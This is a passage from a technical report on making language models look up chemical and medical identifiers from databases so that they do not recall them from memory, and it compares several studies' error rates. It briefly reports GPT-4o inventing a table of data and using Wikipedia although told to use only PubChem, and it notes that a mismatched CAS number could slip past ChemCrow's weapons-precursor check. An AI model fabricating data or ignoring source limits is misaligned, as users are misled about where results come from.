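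Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of the formulas wrong, and the software corrected almost none of them because it couldn't read the subscript characters in the model's answers. A checker for CAS numbers could fail in the same way if it recognised only ordinary hyphens and the model used dashes.

Asking the models to criticize their own answers changed the error rate for formulas by at most one percentage point. Having the model write and answer its own checking questions lowered the rate only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

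These detection rates don't transfer directly to CAS numbers. A CAS number is easier to extract from text than a formation energy because its format is fixed, but a checker also has to handle salts, hydrates and ambiguous names. Comparing formulas would miss some of these problems, because stereoisomers have the same formula.

Polat and colleagues also tried giving the models the PubChem record before they answered. The error rate for formulas fell to 0.2%, compared with 4% with checking afterwards. This required a lookup for every prompt, about three times as many as the checker needed. It was also an easy test for retrieval, because PubChem listed all 141 compounds under the names in the prompts and was the source of the correct answers.

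## Looking identifiers up instead of recalling them

Finding the right record can be much harder than it was in the test by Polat and colleagues. A model that looks up identifiers for real users has to handle vague names, several matching records and long lists, and it can still return a wrong number.

### From a name to a number

A lookup has four steps:

1. The model extracts the substance's name from the user's text and turns it into a search term.
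2. A program searches the database and returns one or more records.
3. The model, or a fixed rule, chooses a record.
4. The model copies the identifier into its answer, or a program does so.

A lookup can return a real CAS number for the wrong substance if the model searches for the wrong name. Suppose a user asks for the CAS number of the ingredient in Fortamet, a brand of metformin hydrochloride. If the model shortens the search term to "metformin", the database correctly returns 657-24-9, but that is the number of the base, not the hydrochloride. Small error rates also add up over several steps. If a lookup has four steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the final number is right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

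*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an early system of this kind that connected GPT-4 to 18 tools. One of them, Name2CAS, searches PubChem for a CAS number using a common name, a systematic name or a SMILES string. GPT-4 wrote the name of the tool it needed and the input for it. The software then paused the model, ran the tool and added the result to the text before GPT-4 continued. GPT-4 no longer had to remember the number, but it still had to write a good search term and read the result correctly. Bran and colleagues warn that a tool is useless if the model gives it "garbage inputs".

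Another ChemCrow tool compares a CAS number with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and the system stops if it finds a match. If the model gave this tool a mismatched number for a listed chemical, the search would probably find nothing and the system would continue.

A model also has to decide whether to search. In *SynAsk*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a chemistry platform with tools that find CAS numbers and convert them back into names. They trained its model to recognise CAS numbers and SMILES strings as identifiers rather than ordinary text. But the platform first drafts an answer from its own knowledge base and calls the tools only if the model judges the draft inadequate. A plausible but wrong CAS number could therefore reach the user without a search. Models may be poor judges of such drafts. In the ChemCrow tests, chemists preferred the answers GPT-4 wrote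 with tools, while a GPT-4 evaluator preferred the more fluent answers GPT-4 wrote without them.

ToxPipe, from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, gives models access to data on more than a million chemicals through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software (Combs, Saddler and colleagues, *ToxPipe*, 2026). Many of its tools return a chemical's properties when the model supplies an identifier. The result is only as reliable as that identifier, which the model may have recalled from memory.

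Combs and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on toxicology questions with and without these additions and found no clear benefit. This is weak evidence about identifiers, because the questions were about toxicology and GPT-5.5 may have been able to answer many of them without the additions.

### A search can return a neighbouring compound

A lookup can return the wrong form of a substance even when no language model is involved. *Librarian* (Ahlberg Weidenfors, Bonnefille and Papazian, 2026) describes a web application of the same name that collects PubChem data for libraries of mass spectra. If a name matches several PubChem records, the application takes the first. If that record is for a salt, it searches again for the parent compound, the drug without its salt component. It recognises salts by the dot that separates components in a SMILES string and by PubChem's "Parent Compound" label.

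A user who enters "metformin hydrochloride" would therefore get the record for metformin. This suits mass spectrometry, where the instrument normally detects the drug separately from the chloride. A buyer who needs the hydrochloride would get the number for metformin instead, even though the software worked as intended. A language model using such a tool might not detect the substitution unless the tool reported it.

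The substitution could also cause a cross-lookup to miss a mismatch. If a program used Librarian to look up both "metformin" and 1115-70-4, the hydrochloride's number, both searches would lead to metformin and the structures would match.

Ahlberg Weidenfors and colleagues tested the searches on 1,200 approved drugs, using names, CAS numbers and SMILES strings from a chemical supplier. They compared the results with PubChem CIDs that they had collected by hand:

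| Search term | Wrong CIDs | Approximate number of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number | 0.8% | 10 |
| Name | 1.3% | 16 |
| SMILES string | 8.2% | 98 |

Most of the SMILES errors came from mistakes in the supplier's strings, such as misplaced double bonds. PubChem could still read these strings, so it returned records for the wrong molecules instead of an error message.

The low error rate for CAS numbers depends on the supplier's numbers being right, so it doesn't apply to numbers that a model recalls. The error rate for names may be higher for obscure compounds than for approved drugs. These figures also don't measure how often someone who wants a salt gets its parent instead, because Librarian is designed to find the parent and the reference CIDs presumably reflect that.

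Some projects have stricter rules for matching names. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) accepted a PubChem record found by name only if the search term exactly matched one of the record's synonyms after the text was standardized. It also recorded whether each structure came from the original paper, PubChem, a reference database or OPSIN. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* also prohibited approximate name matching.

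Exact matching prevents a misspelled name from returning a similar-sounding compound, but it also makes more searches return nothing. It can still return a salt instead of its parent compound, because suppliers sometimes list "Metformin" as a synonym for the hydrochloride. A lookup tool should therefore return the record's full name and formula with the number, and report any switch from a salt to its parent.

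### Choosing from five candidates

Born and colleagues tested retrieval on the same hospital notes they had used to measure recall. The model first extracted medical phrases from a note without assigning codes. A program then converted each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the five SNOMED CT names with the most similar embeddings. The model chose one of the five codes or wrote nine zeros if none was suitable.

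The table compares this with the task in which the models also extracted the phrases but supplied the codes from memory. F1 again combines precision and recall. The overlap score compares the stretches of text the model assigns to each code with those assigned to it in the reference labels.

| Model | Method | Non-existent, share of distinct codes | Outdated, share of distinct codes | F1 | Overlap |
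|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Memory | 28.3% | 4.6% | 55.4% | 5.4% |
| | Retrieval | 0% | 0.6% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Memory | 24.9% | 4.7% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| | Retrieval | 0.02% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory | 34.5% | 4.3% | 44.1% | 4.8% |
| | Retrieval | 0.02% | 0.6% | 22.1% | 14.1% |

Retrieval almost eliminated non-existent codes. The two Claude models each produced one, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop", and both codes were malformed, which is consistent with copying errors. Outdated codes also became much rarer, and the few that remained probably came from retired concepts in the search index.

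Retrieval appeared to make the models much less accurate when measured by F1 score, but more accurate when measured by overlap score. When the researchers gave partial credit for codes with similar meanings, the overlap scores rose to 41–45% with retrieval and 17–27% without it.

The F1 scores from memory are also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 45.0% when it extracted the phrases itself, but it coded only 29.8% of the phrases correctly when the researchers gave it all of them. The 45.0% may include phrases that the model found but coded wrongly, or reflect a different method of averaging. In either case, the drop in F1 is weak evidence that retrieval made the coding worse.

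Even if the drop is real, it applies to this pipeline and not to retrieval in general. The model could not choose the right code if it wasn't among the five candidates. Born and colleagues kept the list short to limit prompt length and did not try to optimize the search. The search also used each phrase without the surrounding note and compared it only with SNOMED CT's full names, so an abbreviation such as "MCH" had to match "mean corpuscular hemoglobin" without context.

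KIRI, a dictionary-based system, reached an F1 score of 77.6% on the same notes, and every code it produced existed. It had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on other notes labelled in the same way, but its score shows that a system can avoid invented codes and still find most of the right ones.

Retrieval also worked better in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, a test with 437 Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a search engine for primary care codes. The search covered 73,563 terms, including everyday expressions and acronyms, for only about 1,300 categories. Taking the first result gave an F1 score of 0.80. The best model, GPT-4.5, raised the score to 0.86 when given 10 candidates and 0.87 when given 100.

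A longer list made little difference there because the search usually put a suitable code near the top. When the researchers counted only phrases for which the results contained a suitable code, the models' scores rose by about 4% at most. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the choice of code or from mistakes in the reference labels. Some models were less accurate than the search engine's first result. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.77 with 10 candidates, and taking the first result would also have been cheaper.

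### Asking for an answer or for a query

A model with web access can answer a question about PubChem directly, or it can write a query for PubChem to run. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* (Sze and Hassoun, 2025) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o and eight tasks from a published PubChem guide. The tasks included finding compounds similar to losartan, a blood pressure drug, and listing the stereoisomers of valsartan, a related drug.

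When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the results, it fully answered none of the eight tasks. Three answers were partly right, four were wrong, and for the remaining task it told the user to search PubChem. More detailed prompts didn't help, and in one case GPT-4o responded with a table of made-up data. It also used Wikipedia for some answers, although the prompts told it to use only PubChem.

Among the errors, GPT-4o gave the wrong PubChem CIDs for candesartan and olmesartan, and it interpreted "losartan" as including its salt, losartan sodium.

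The researchers then asked for web addresses that would make PubChem run the search. This was possible for five of the tasks, and GPT-4o wrote working addresses for three, two of which required the user to complete several steps. One passage in the paper gives the number of working addresses as four, but the task-by-task results support three.

A query returns CIDs from PubChem, so the model can't invent them. The model can still write a query that runs but retrieves the wrong record, such as the one for the salt instead of the base.

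The score of zero out of eight is a poor guide to how well a current model with database access would find an identifier. The test used an older model that could not run its own queries during the test. Current models often can, and they can correct a query that fails. The tasks were also harder than finding the CID for a name, which takes one simple query. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with a 2026 model.

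### Copying the result

A model can find the right record and still miscopy the number. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write Python code that exactly reproduced lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers, with 2,200 attempts at each list length.

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied exactly | Attempts with every number |
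|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 41.3% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% |

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied every list of 100 numbers perfectly, but it copied an average of 73.9% of the numbers from lists of 300 and 35.9% from lists of 500. Some models stopped partway, possibly because they reached their output limit. In 45% of the attempts at 300 numbers and 57% at 500, they instead wrote something that resembled code but contained none of the numbers.

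CAS numbers should be easier to copy than the decimals in the example prompts. Those decimals have 28 digits each, while a CAS number has at most 10, so 100 of the decimals contain as many digits as 280 of the longest CAS numbers. The study also didn't include the strongest commercial models.

The retrieval test by Born and colleagues suggests that stronger models rarely miscopy short codes. Non-existent codes made up 0.003% of the two Claude models' output, or about one in 33,000. However, the models chose from five candidates at a time for each phrase rather than transcribing a list of hundreds.

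Haque and colleagues counted a number as correct if it appeared anywhere in the code, so their test could not detect numbers assigned to the wrong variable. In a table of chemicals, this mistake could be worse than a wrong digit. If a model skips one CAS number and moves the rest up a row, every number after the gap is real and has a valid check digit, but belongs to the substance in the next row. Checking only that each number exists would not catch the error. A program would have to compare each number with the name beside it.

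### Letting a program write the identifier

One way to avoid copying errors is to have the model choose a record and a program write the identifier. Szeider (2026) tested this in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 104 incomplete descriptions of computer science papers and searched for the papers in DBLP, a bibliographic database. In one version, the model wrote out each reference itself, and in the other, it passed the record's key to a program that fetched the reference and saved it to a file. The table shows the averages from three runs.

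| Result | Model writes the reference | Program writes the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The whole improvement came from references that the model would have left incomplete, such as by omitting page numbers. Neither version changed any details into wrong ones. The share of wrong papers hardly changed, because the program accurately copied whichever record the model had chosen. The benefit would probably be smaller for a single CAS number, which has no optional parts, but it could be large for a long list.

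In a chemical version, the model could pass a PubChem CID to a program that copies the CAS number from the record. The model would still have to write the CID, which has no check digit, and a mistyped CID would often belong to another compound. The program could prevent this by accepting only CIDs from the search results.

The main drawback is that developers have to build extra software for the export. Users also get a file or a separate field instead of a number in the model's text. If the model never receives the exported record, it can't alert the user if the name in the record looks wrong.

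### Restricting the answer to the candidates

A program can also reject any identifier that isn't in the search results. A stricter method, constrained decoding, prevents the model from writing such an identifier. At each step, the software blocks every token that could not continue one of the permitted identifiers. Born and colleagues only instructed their models to choose from the list. Either method would have blocked the two non-existent codes.

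Rejecting an answer takes almost no compute, while constrained decoding requires control over how the software selects tokens. A larger drawback of constrained decoding is that if the right identifier is missing from the list, the model can only choose a wrong one. It then produces a mismatched identifier where it might otherwise have fabricated a number that a check digit or lookup could catch.

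A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the right substance, but it takes more computation and can make weak models less accurate. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, the F1 score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 0.51 with 10 candidates to 0.13 with 100.

### Letting the model decline

A model that chooses from a list therefore needs a way to reject all the candidates. The prompts in both medical coding studies provided one, but in the test of primary care codes, most models still tended to choose a code when none of the results was suitable. A prompt that requires a number in every answer, like the one Ahn and colleagues used for OMOP codes, makes this tendency worse.

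Ordinary software can make some of these decisions more reliably, for example by returning "no match" when the search finds no exact name.

Declining also has a cost, because a cautious model will reject some correct answers. Suppose a user looks up 1,000 chemical names, and the search results include the right substance for 900 of them. A model that has to choose gets 95% of those 900 right and the other 100 names wrong. If it can decline, it might do so for 70 of the 100 names without a correct candidate, but also for 60 of the 900 others, including 45 that it would have got right:

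| | Must choose | Can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 810 |
| Wrong | 145 | 60 |
| No answer | 0 | 130 |

The share of wrong numbers among the answers falls from 14.5% to 6.9%, but someone has to look up the remaining 130 names by hand. At three minutes each, that is six and a half hours of work to avoid 85 wrong numbers.
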